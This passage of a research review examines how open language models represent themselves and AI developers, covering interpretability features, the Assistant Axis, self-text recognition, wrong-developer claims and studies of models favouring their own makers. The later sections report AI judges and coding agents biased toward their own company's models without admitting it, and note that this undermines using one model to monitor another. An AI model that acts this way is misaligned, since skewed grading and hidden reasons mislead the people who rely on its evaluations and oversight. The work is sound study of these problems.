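The third interpretation of the steered responses seems the most likely on the published evidence, though the words form a whole instruction and not just a name. The texts that activate the feature are good evidence that it has some connection with OpenAI. They are enough to show name detection but not entity representation, because the paper doesn't report a test on text that refers to OpenAI without naming it, such as "The assistant made by Sam Altman's company refused".

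The first two interpretations are unusually hard to separate in gpt-oss-20b because OpenAI developed it. A fact about the company is often also a fact about the model, and "trained by OpenAI" is true of both ChatGPT and gpt-oss-20b. Even if the feature fully represented OpenAI, this would show only that a model represents its own developer, not that it represents other developers in a similar way.

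The GPT feature in Gemma 3 27B would make a better test case, because Google developed Gemma. If mild amplification made Gemma discuss OpenAI's products while still describing itself as Google's model, the feature would be about other systems. If Gemma instead claimed to be ChatGPT, the test would be worth repeating with unrelated features before concluding anything about Gemma's identity.

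## Whether models represent themselves apart from other AI systems

When a user asks Gemma what it is, the model may use the same internal concept of a chatbot that it uses for text about ChatGPT, a separate representation of itself, or both. If its representations of itself and of other AI systems share features, a feature that is active on news about ChatGPT also affects how the model describes itself, and amplifying that feature would change how it describes both itself and ChatGPT.

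### Features that respond to questions about the model

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues examined which features activated when a user asked Claude 3 Sonnet about itself. They found features for robots, destructive AI, consciousness and ghosts, and warned against reading these as signs of self-awareness. A model needs some representation of consciousness even to write "I'm an AI and I'm not conscious." Still, the features suggest that Sonnet used general ideas about AI, many of them familiar from fiction, when asked about itself.

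A list of features that respond to questions about the model doesn't show which of them would respond just as strongly to questions about ChatGPT. A feature for robots, for example, would probably respond to both. Outsiders can't run this comparison on Sonnet because it is a closed model. Sonnet also dates from March 2024, and newer models may differ.

A feature in layer 12 of the chat version of Gemma 3 12B, an open model, may be a counterpart. On Neuronpedia, GPT-5 mini labeled it as sentences in which the assistant states its role and safety limits, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labeled it only "answer questions". The feature is active on about one token in 24. Even in chat logs, that is too often for a feature that responds only to self-description. The list of words it promotes includes "chatbots", but the strongest promoted and suppressed words both score 0.71, so the list is probably noise.

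*When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) reports a direction for self-referential processing. The words that models used to describe themselves corresponded to activity inside the model, while the same words in other contexts did not, so the result is hard to explain as simple word detection. A control such as asking the model to describe how ChatGPT works would show whether the direction is specific to the model or applies to AI in general.

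### The Assistant Axis

The most detailed work on how open models represent their own role comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and used whole directions in the residual stream instead of SAE features. They had each model play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. Five prompts per character and 240 questions gave 1,200 responses for each, and the researchers averaged the activations over the responses that fitted the character. They did the same for the model's ordinary behaviour, with no character to play. The axis is the difference:

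v = (average for the default assistant) − (average over all the characters)

A response that lies far along v comes from a model acting as its usual self.

The axis closely matches the main direction along which the characters differ. The default assistant sits near one end of that direction, 3% of the characters' range away from it. On each of the next nine directions, it is at least 27% of the range from either end. The characters nearest to the assistant include generalists, interpreters and reviewers. Google, Alibaba and Meta trained the three models separately, yet the characters' positions along the main direction correlate above 0.92 between every pair of models. This suggests that much of what a model represents about its own role is common to chatbots.

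Steering shows that the model's account of its name, its developer and its status as an AI depends on this role. When the researchers told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked for its name, it answered that it was Qwen, from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. When they steered it away from the assistant end, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

None of this shows that the axis separates the model from other AI systems, because it contrasts an assistant with an average of many characters, most of them nothing like an assistant. Llama playing ChatGPT might well be close to Llama acting as itself on this axis. Adding ChatGPT, Claude and an invented assistant to the list of characters would show whether it is, and whether some other direction separates these roles from Llama acting as itself.

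Part of the axis doesn't concern AI. Lu and colleagues used the axis from chat models to steer base models, which haven't been trained as assistants. When steered towards the assistant end, the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B more often completed "My job is to" with descriptions of the work of therapists or consultants. The researchers conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters and becomes associated with AI later in training.

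This seems to conflict with the robots and ghosts in Claude 3 Sonnet, since the ghost is among the characters furthest from the assistant in Llama. But the Claude study asked the model about itself, while Lu and colleagues mostly had models answer questions about other matters. They also found that users who press a model about its own nature push it away from the assistant end, while requests for help with code keep it there. A model that talks about itself may therefore be in a different internal state from one that acts as itself, so researchers who look for a self-representation need to test both.

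### Recognising its own text

A model that represents itself apart from other AI systems might also recognise its own writing. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) tested this in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, using pairs of texts, one by Llama 3 8B Instruct and one by a person or another model. At first Llama could tell its own texts from those of other AI systems in three of four collections, but its texts were often longer, and it used length as a clue. After the researchers trimmed all texts to the same length, it could still tell its own writing from human writing but mostly failed to tell it from that of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and older Llama models.

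Llama did worse when it saw one text at a time. Across the four collections, it gave its own text a higher probability of being its own than it gave the human text in 57%, 61%, 52% and 66% of cases. Guessing would give 50%, and the 52% result was not clearly above chance. The base version scored between 48% and 51%. This supports the researchers' view that the chat model learned what its own replies look like during the training that the base version did not have.

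To find the internal basis of these answers, they took 290 pairs that Llama had judged correctly, subtracted its average activations for the human texts from those for its own, and removed the parts related to answer words such as "Yes" and "My". Adding the resulting direction in layers 14 to 16 could make the model claim to have written every text it saw, and subtracting it could make the model deny having written any of them. Removing the direction altogether cut its claims of authorship from about 50% of texts to under 30%, and did not affect its answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions.

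Ackerman and Panickssery show convincingly that Llama uses this direction when it judges authorship. It is much less certain that the direction represents Llama in particular. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, and those that activated it least were unpleasant or technical. Since the researchers built it from a contrast with human writing, it may represent "sounds like a chatbot", which leads the model to answer "I wrote this". If so, a typical ChatGPT reply should activate it too, and the failure to tell AI systems apart after trimming suggests that it would.

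A newer study found a far stronger signal but has the same gap. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, had open models summarize BBC news articles in a sentence or two. They averaged each summary's activations and trained a linear classifier to separate the model's summaries from human ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier scored an AUROC of 99.2% without access to the article. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen summary by the model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so guessing would score 50%. A simpler measure, how predictable the text was to the model, scored 48%.

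The researchers trained this probe only to distinguish a model's text from people's, so it may have learned to detect machine-written text. It worked about equally well at every layer after the first, which fits detection of wording and style better than detection of an abstract concept of self. In another experiment, Ardoin and colleagues separated several AI sources, but these were copies of one model, each steered with a different random direction to mark its text. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) applies the same kind of tool to machine-written text in general. To test for a representation of self, a probe would have to separate a model's own text from that of other AI systems, matched for length, topic and tone.

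Models' own answers suggest that they have difficulty telling their writing from that of other models. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models write 2,000 texts and then asked each model whether it had written them. The models averaged 82% accuracy on texts of about 100 words and 72% on texts of about 500, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering "no". When asked to choose the writer from a list of all ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, close to chance.

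A model could recognise its own text without relying on style. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers put words into a model's reply. The results suggest that models compare such words with their own earlier activity, which carries information about what they were going to write. Words from ChatGPT would fail this check even if their style matched the model's. The check needs that earlier activity, so it could work within a conversation but not on a text the model wrote last week.

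Recognising an AI conversation partner is a different task again, because the partner may be trying to write like a person. A possible starting point is the set of conversations in the Assistant Axis study, in which GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 played human users with everyday requests. Researchers could add matching conversations from real users, train a probe on the target model's activations to tell the two kinds apart, and test it on a partner model left out of training. If the probe failed on that model, it had probably learned the style of particular partners.

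### Models that name the wrong developer

Identity confusion suggests that a model's distinction between itself and other AI systems can be weak. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, list six forms. A model may give the wrong name, link to another company's service, claim abilities it lacks, describe itself wrongly, claim a false affiliation or name the wrong creator. They found identity confusion in 7 of the 27 models they tested. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, has sent a user to OpenAI's developer pages. Google's Gemini-Pro has claimed, when asked in Chinese, to be Baidu's model Wenxin.

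*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. Five of the 11 named OpenAI, more than any other company. When the researchers asked the 11 again in several ways, six never named the right developer, two were partly confused, and three corrected themselves after the researchers pointed to the address of the service they were running on. The share of confused models is close to the 2024 figure, but *Just Ask* didn't count models that got only their own name or version wrong, so the two figures don't show that the problem has stayed the same.

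*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) used 12 indirect prompts designed to make models more likely to confuse their identity. One asks which organization a detective in a low-budget film would name as the model's maker. Krishna and Jain ran ten conversations per prompt with each of 16 models, but skipped the three prompts with images for text-only models. According to an AI judge, the share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a wrong identity ranged from 0% to 82%, with MiniMax-M2.5 the highest. Including hedged and role-played claims raised that model's figure to 96%. GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B were near zero. Most wrong claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

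These percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use, since a model that names OpenAI in a detective story may be doing so only as part of the fiction. The judge was also inconsistent about which claims were direct, and no human checked all the verdicts. Comparing versions of a model is more informative because the prompts were the same. The share of direct wrong claims fell from 61% in Kimi K2.5 to 11% in Kimi K2.6, and from 74% in Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% in Qwen3.6-Plus.

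### Copied text or a default name

One explanation for identity confusion is that the training text contains other models' outputs. A model trained on many replies beginning "I am ChatGPT" may repeat them when a user asks who it is. Zheng and colleagues take the six persistent cases as evidence for this explanation. Krishna and Jain suspect distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, but say their evidence is only correlational.

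Li and colleagues found that the outputs of models that misidentified themselves differed considerably from those of the models they named, and concluded that the cause was hallucination, not reuse. The difference is good evidence that a company had not simply relabelled ChatGPT. It is weaker evidence that the company's model was not trained on text from ChatGPT, because a model could learn how ChatGPT introduces itself from a small share of its training data and write differently on everything else.

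The other explanation is that the model represents itself through a general concept of an AI assistant, has learned its own name only weakly, and defaults to the name most often associated with assistants. The results of Bai and colleagues fit this explanation well. When the models had to name the writer of each 500-word text, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although these had written only 40% of the texts. Their stated reasons often linked good writing with those two families. GPT-5 ruled out GPT-5 as the writer of one text on the grounds that OpenAI hadn't released it yet. A model's training text mostly predates the model, so it contains far more about older competing models than about the model itself.

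Gemini-Pro's claim to be Wenxin, Baidu's model, is evidence against the idea that models give the same default chatbot name in every language. A default could still explain the claim if it depended on the language, since Wenxin may have been the usual example of a chatbot in Chinese text. Copying would explain the claim equally well if Gemini's Chinese training data included replies from Wenxin.

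The large improvements between versions don't require a change in the general representation either. Suppose, as a simplification, that each conversation is a choice between a wrong name and the right one, and that p is the probability of the wrong one:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w − s

Here w is how strongly the general representation favours the wrong name, and s is how strongly training on the model's own identity favours the right one. Qwen's fall from 74% to 14% lowers the left side from 1.0 to −1.8. If w stayed the same, s rose by about 2.9. The newer model could still have the older one's default name, but its own name now usually outweighs that default. In that case, suppressing the features for its own name should bring the wrong name back.

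Both explanations can be true, because the default name could come from copied text. They differ over what the model associates the wrong name with. If it associates the name with copied introductions, the error should appear mainly in first-person answers and depend on the wording of the question. If it associates the name with AI assistants in general, it should also name OpenAI when asked who developed an unfamiliar assistant.

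Features can provide more direct evidence. When a confused model is asked "Which company made you?", a researcher could use attribution to find the features that favour "OpenAI" over its real developer. High scores for features that respond to stock phrases, such as "a large language model trained by", would suggest that the model is copying text. A high score for a general feature for AI assistants would suggest that it is giving a default name, especially if suppressing that feature removed the error for both the model itself and the unfamiliar assistant. The model should still be able to say who makes ChatGPT after the suppression, since otherwise the intervention would have removed knowledge about OpenAI rather than the default. Qwen3 8B claimed under steering that OpenAI had trained it, and the same test could show whether the steering had activated such a feature.

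### An experiment with three names

The chat version of Gemma 3 27B would suit a direct test because published dictionaries cover all its layers and include a feature whose label includes Gemma. The researcher would insert each test sentence into Gemma's replies in three versions, one naming Gemma, one ChatGPT and one Quillmar, an invented assistant. An introduction to each conversation would state that all three are AI assistants, because Gemma is also a woman's name and the name Quillmar alone would not indicate an assistant. The researcher would then record each feature's highest activation in the inserted sentence.

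| Sentence in Gemma's reply | Feature for the name "Gemma" | Feature for the first person | Feature for AI assistants | Feature for the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I refused" | Low | High | High | High |
| "I am Gemma, and I refused" | High | High | High | High |
| "I am ChatGPT, and I refused" | Low | High | High | Uncertain |
| "I am Quillmar, and I refused" | Low | High | High | Uncertain |
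| "Gemma refused" | High | Low | High | High |
| "ChatGPT refused" | Low | Low | High | Low |
| "Quillmar refused" | Low | Low | High | Low |

The uncertain cases depend on what "the model itself" means. A feature that represents whichever system is producing the text should stay active when Gemma's reply includes "I am ChatGPT", while a feature for the identity the model currently claims should not. The researcher should also put "I refused" in the user's message, where "I" refers to a person, to distinguish a first-person feature, which would be active there, from a self-representation, which would not. A feature that is active on Gemma and ChatGPT but not on Quillmar represents familiar assistants.

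With about 262,000 features in a dictionary, some will fit any pattern by chance. If one in a thousand did, about 262 features would look like self-representations. The researcher should choose candidates with one set of sentences and test them on another, with different verbs and rival AI systems. If chance matches in the two sets were independent, on average fewer than one false candidate would pass both rounds.

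A feature that passes might still represent Gemma only as a product, as other features represent ChatGPT, with no special link to "I". Renaming the model would help to distinguish a feature for the product from a feature for the self. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, show that a little training can change how a model answers questions about itself. They asked five open models whether an identical copy running elsewhere was the same self, and under 1% of the answers were yes. After training on 1,200 short dialogues that defined "I" as the model's weights, 70% of the answers were yes. The dialogues came close to stating that answer. The study also measured only what the models wrote, so it is unknown whether any internal representation of the self changed.

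Similar training could teach a copy of Gemma that its name is Quillmar. A feature for the model itself should then become active on "Quillmar refused" and less active on "Gemma refused", while a feature for the product should remain active on the old name. The dictionary may fit the retrained model less well, so the researcher would first need to check that unrelated features still behave as before.

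The last step is to suppress the remaining candidate features and ask the original Gemma which company made it and which company made ChatGPT. If only the first answer changes, the model uses those features to answer about itself but not about ChatGPT. If both answers get worse, it uses them for both.

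## What the features show about models' views of other developers

Showing that an open model has a view of OpenAI takes more than finding a feature that responds to the word "OpenAI". It requires separate evidence that the model can tell OpenAI from other developers, that it knows things about the company, and that it regards the company favourably or unfavourably. The published evidence on features about AI developers falls well short of showing that models regard these companies favourably or unfavourably.

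### From a name to a view

The GPT feature in Gemma 3 27B seems to respond to Vicuna and LLaMA as well as ChatGPT, so it isn't evidence that Gemma distinguishes OpenAI's models from others. Gemma can surely tell these models apart, but it may use other features to do so. The published tests of the OpenAI feature in gpt-oss-20b show that it detects the company's name, but not that it holds knowledge about the company.

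The weakest inference is from knowledge of a developer to a view of it. A model trained on thousands of articles about OpenAI can complete both "Critics of OpenAI say" and "Admirers of OpenAI say", and both require knowledge of the company. A view would also have to bias the model's own judgments for or against OpenAI.

A model can also know about a developer that has no feature of its own in the dictionary, and it could be biased against that developer, so the lack of a feature doesn't show that the model is unbiased.

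### Two features that carry a stance

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Qwen3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B, using the same kind of crosscoder as for gpt-oss-20b. They found two features that come much closer to a stance, though towards a ruling party and a country rather than a company.

The feature in Qwen concerns alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). When asked about Tiananmen Square, Qwen normally refuses to answer. Amplifying the feature made it write something close to propaganda, and subtracting the feature made it give a more truthful answer. The feature in Llama concerns American exceptionalism. Amplifying it turned a balanced answer into a strong assertion that the United States is superior.

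The researchers then steered each feature at a range of strengths on 30 prompts. Claude 4.1 Opus rated each response for coherence and for how closely it followed the relevant narrative. Llama's score for American exceptionalism rose with the strength of steering. Qwen's score for CCP alignment rose when they added the feature and fell when they subtracted it. Both models' text stayed coherent, whereas gpt-oss-20b mentioned ChatGPT reliably only after its output had begun to break down. The Llama and Qwen features each had almost no effect in the other model, though a poor conversion of the feature's direction would give the same result.

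A feature for propaganda or national pride in general might also produce these scores, so the researchers tried prompts about other countries. The models began to write about the CCP and American superiority instead of praising those countries, which suggests that each feature is specific to one country. The models also wrote about these subjects with a slant, so the result shows more than Claude's repeated mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, which were only a change of subject.

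The evidence that the model has a stance is stronger for Qwen than for Llama. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer the question about Tiananmen Square, and subtracting the feature removed the refusal, so the feature appears to influence Qwen's ordinary behavior. Llama's unsteered answer was balanced, and subtracting its feature produced nothing interpretable. The Llama result shows that the model can express a slant when steered, but not that it normally has one.

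Besides the three runs with different random seeds, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained two crosscoders that reserved fewer features for each model. The CCP feature appeared in all five runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four. Narrower features, for topics such as the sovereignty of Taiwan, appeared in two or three. The small DeepSeek model also has a CCP feature, but DeepSeek built it on Qwen3 8B, so this isn't an independent replication.

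Other features looked just as political from the texts that activated them, including one related to the Falun Gong in Qwen and one related to conflicts with Native Americans in Llama, but steering with them had no consistent effect. For most of the known features for AI developers, researchers have labels and activating texts but no steering results.

A researcher might get a comparable result for a developer by adding Gemma's feature for OpenAI while the model answers 30 disputed questions about the company, such as whether a particular complaint against it is fair. At strengths where the text is still coherent, adding the feature would make the answers more favourable to OpenAI and subtracting it would make them less so, while answers about Google and Toyota would stay the same. The judge would rate how favourable the answers are, whereas for gpt-oss-20b it counted how often they mentioned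 the company. To show that the stance normally affects the model's answers, as it does in Qwen, the researcher would also have to find that the unsteered model favours OpenAI and that subtracting the feature removes this preference. The researcher should also check whether the feature is active on other companies' press releases, because a feature for promotional writing could pass most of these tests.

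### Favouritism in what models write

Several studies have found that models favour particular developers, usually their own. These studies all measured what the models wrote, not what happened inside the models.

The largest effects come from a word-association task. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of positive words such as "love" and negative words such as "war", and asked them to write one of two names after each, for example "GPT" or "Gemini". When used through their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 paired 87% to 98% of the words in their own favour, where 50% would mean no preference.

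When the researchers repeated the test on GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the preference disappeared, with scores of 51% and 53%. The website's system prompt apparently begins by identifying the model as ChatGPT, but the API doesn't supply a system prompt. The researchers therefore gave the models an identity, sometimes the true one and sometimes a rival's. The table shows how often the models then favoured their real name or real developer.

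| Model | Preference measured | Told its true identity | Told it is the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT over Gemini | 94% | under 1% |
| GPT-4o | GPT over Claude | 91% | under 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini over GPT | 99% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini over Claude | 90% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI over Google | 98% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI over Anthropic | 91% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google over OpenAI | 85% | 44% |
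| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google over Anthropic | 74% | 13% |

The models almost always favoured the identity they were assigned, even when it was an invented model called Kingo. Models told they were Kingo also favoured its invented maker, Ramp AI. Open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families showed the same pattern for model names.

"You are not ChatGPT" didn't have the same effect as "You are ChatGPT", so mentioning a name wasn't enough to cause the preference. Telling the models to be neutral barely reduced it, which Lehr and colleagues take as evidence that the models weren't just playing a role. That evidence is less convincing, since a model could play ChatGPT and also be bad at following an instruction to be neutral. In another test, models with no assigned identity linked positive words with "me". The simplest explanation of all these results is that the models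 associate themselves with good things, and the prompt determines which name counts as "me". If so, GPT-4o could favor OpenAI without having a stored preference for it, and studying an OpenAI feature on its own would miss the cause.

The bias carried over to practical judgments, where it was smaller. In one test, GPT-4o rated the safety of a hospital chatbot on a seven-point scale. When told it was ChatGPT, it gave a GPT-powered chatbot 4.77 and a Gemini-powered one 4.61. When told it was Gemini, it gave the GPT-powered chatbot 4.57 and the Gemini-powered one 5.12.

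In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models favour their own developers when discussing bad news. They asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative stories concerning those companies, and judge models rated how favourable each answer was. The researchers adjusted for the fact that some companies have worse scandals and some models are kinder to everyone. For example, suppose a company's models average 0.60 on stories about that company and 0.55 on other stories, on a scale from 0 to 1, while other companies' models average 0.50 and 0.52 on the same two sets. The company's models then show favouritism of roughly 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07.

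The real figures were 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. The experiment found no evidence of partiality for Alibaba, Meta or Google. Finke and Casper say that companies may have intended the effect, it may be a side effect of training, or the models may have developed a goal of protecting their makers, but their experiment can't distinguish between these causes. The DeepSeek result is the most useful for research on features because DeepSeek's models are open-weight.

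Favouritism can also affect answers to questions that aren't about the company. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user considering an investment in a named AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. In another test, the user has a job offer that pays more but sounds less interesting, and asks for research on how much interesting work matters. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can reshape their jobs in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but only 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. The relevant research is the same either way, so the company's name must have influenced the selection.

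### Texts credited to different models

A cleaner way to measure favouritism is to change only a text's supposed author. Popov (2026) did this in *Same Text, Different Filename* with four of his own texts, which GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon graded from 0 to 10. The filename credited each text to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, one of two people or nobody. On average, GPT graded texts 0.04 points lower under its own label than under its rivals' labels, Claude 0.10 points lower and Gemini 0.05 points higher.

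These averages combine very different results for different texts. Sonnet gave a book extract 0.56 points less under Claude's name than under its rivals' names, but it gave an exam answer 0.75 points more. The label's effect also depended on how Sonnet received the text. The Claude label raised the exam answer's average grade from 3.56 to 4.25 when the filename was written into the prompt, but lowered it from 4.77 to 4.49 when Sonnet opened the text as an uploaded file. A stable opinion of Anthropic would be unlikely to produce these results.

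Labels that mark a text as the judge's own seem to have a more consistent effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, five of them open-weight, each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then grade one another's choices. The researchers labelled each set either as the judge's own or as the work of "another language model". All ten judges scored sets higher when they were labelled "your own selection", by an average of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had made the choice. A developer's reputation can't explain the difference, because the labels named no company. Even a plain "LLM" label can shift a judge's answers, but the direction varies. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), the label slightly lowered Mistral's agreement with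 a set of statements and slightly raised that of OpenAI's o3-mini.

Betley and colleagues tested whether coding agents favour answers credited to particular models. One model wrote all the answers, but a spreadsheet credited them at random to four different models. An unbiased grader would pick each label 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code picked answers labelled Claude 3 Opus 37% of the time and those labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time. OpenAI's Codex favoured GPT-4o over Claude 3 Opus on general questions, but not on proofs. Both agents also preferred answers credited to more capable models, so part of the effect probably comes from using reputation as a shortcut.

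None of these experiments identifies a feature. Many used closed models, and the tests on open-weight models recorded only answers and scores.

### Crediting one passage to several developers

An experiment on an open model could connect the two kinds of evidence. Gemma 3 27B would again be a good choice. The researcher would give it a passage to grade from 1 to 9 and credit the same passage in turn to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and an invented company, Quillmar AI. Gemma assigns a probability p to each possible grade, so the average grade can be calculated without drawing many samples:

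R = 1·p_1 + 2·p_2 + … + 9·p_9

The label effect for OpenAI is the difference between two such averages:

E = R(OpenAI) − R(Quillmar AI)

In Popov's first study, the effect of a label on Sonnet's grades varied between texts with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points. If the effect varied that much in Gemma, the researcher would need roughly 300 passages for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.05 points between two developers.

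While Gemma reads each passage, the researcher would record the features for each developer and a positive–negative direction:

v = (average activations on praise) − (average activations on criticism)

The praise and criticism should concern bakeries, hotels and other businesses outside AI, so that the direction v doesn't just pick up text about AI companies. If the OpenAI label shifts both the activations along v and the grade the same way, the label may be affecting the grade through a general representation of good and bad.

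Next, the researcher would remove the OpenAI feature by subtracting its contribution at every token, x' = x − f·d, and measure the label effect again. Suppose, as an invented example, that the average grade is 6.80 for OpenAI and 6.50 for Quillmar AI, so the label effect E is 0.30. If E falls to 0.02 without the OpenAI feature, but stays near 0.28 when the researcher instead removes unrelated features of similar strength, then the label affects the grade mainly through the OpenAI feature. The researcher would have to remove related features in several layers, because attention may have copied the name's information elsewhere before the layer that contains the OpenAI feature.

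This would still not show that the feature represents a stance, because it may only encode which name is on the label. In that case, removing the feature would eliminate the label effect just as crossing out the name would. The researcher should also ask Gemma who wrote the passage.

| Label effect without the feature | Can Gemma still say who wrote the passage? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
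| Unchanged | Yes | The grade doesn't depend on this feature, or other features can replace it |
| Gone | No | The feature carries the name, and the preference arises elsewhere |
| Gone | Yes | The feature carries information that favours or disfavours the developer |

Only the last result would be good evidence that the feature itself encodes a stance. Removing only the part of the feature's direction that lies along v would also be a useful test, because it should leave most of the information about the name intact.

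The results of Lehr and colleagues suggest repeating the experiments with different identities in the prompt. If the feature for Google raises grades only when Gemma represents itself as a Google model, the effect is a form of self-preference. If the feature raises grades whatever identity Gemma is assigned, Gemma's view of Google is more stable.

Gemma's written reasons for its grades could not replace this experiment. Betley and colleagues checked 250 runs per agent on each set of questions, and none mentioned using the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports a similar omission by judges that ranked experts above people in general, people above language models, and language models above unknown sources.

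### Reputation or judgment

Features for AI developers may simply record how often people write about a company and what they tend to say. A feature for OpenAI might then be close to features for lawsuits or praise because those subjects appear together in the news. A stronger explanation is that these features also affect the model's judgments, so that it grades an answer differently when the answer is credited to OpenAI.

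Some of the behavioural evidence fits the modest explanation. In the word-association task, Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, over Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei at least 95% of the time, even when told it was a rival's model. GPT-4o also preferred Pichai to Altman, even under its true identity. Lehr and colleagues attribute this to how well known the three men are. A preference that persists across assigned identities could come from a model's training text.

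The best argument for the stronger explanation is that a company's name on a label changes some grades. When the name is the only difference between two prompts, its effect has to pass through the model's activations, and a feature that responds to the name is an obvious candidate for carrying it. The CCP feature in Qwen shows that a single feature can combine a subject with a slant. Reputation for ability doesn't fully explain the results with coding agents. When Betley and colleagues asked the agents to rate the models' capabilities, the ratings didn't match the agents' choices between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o.

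Neither explanation accounts for Kingo, an invented model that no training text describes. It had no reputation to record, so no stored feature could have influenced the judgment. Much of the favouritism may instead come from a link that the judging model forms between a name and itself while reading the prompt. For now, the modest explanation fits the developer features better, because researchers haven't shown that any of these features changes a judgment.

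Whether developer features only record reputation or also affect judgments matters when models grade or supervise other models. If they only record reputation, a strong activation during grading shows that the grader has identified who wrote the answer, and an alarm based on that feature would go off whenever a company's name appeared. If they affect the grader's judgments, the same activation could warn of bias, and suppressing it might make the grades fairer. Betley and colleagues point out that even subtle favouritism towards models from the same company would undermine using one model to monitor another.

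Hiding the names is a sensible precaution under either explanation. When Betley and colleagues told the coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to load only the questions and answers, the label bias disappeared in both. A vaguer instruction, to load whatever was appropriate for a fair assessment, worked only for Claude Code.

However, hiding authors' names doesn't guarantee equal treatment. In a second study, Popov had the three models write 90 texts and grade them without author labels. After he adjusted for each grader's strictness and each model's writing quality, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its own family's texts 0.34 points more than expected and Gemini 4 Argon gave its own 0.55 more, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave its own 0.28 less. Chae and colleagues found that judges did not prefer their own unlabelled choices once they controlled for quality and excluded two judges whose scores varied too little,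 with at least 81% falling on two neighbouring values. Their judges compared lists of ready-made story elements, so there was no writing style to recognise. A grader may therefore favour prose that resembles its own, and a feature that responds to developers' names would not reveal that preference.
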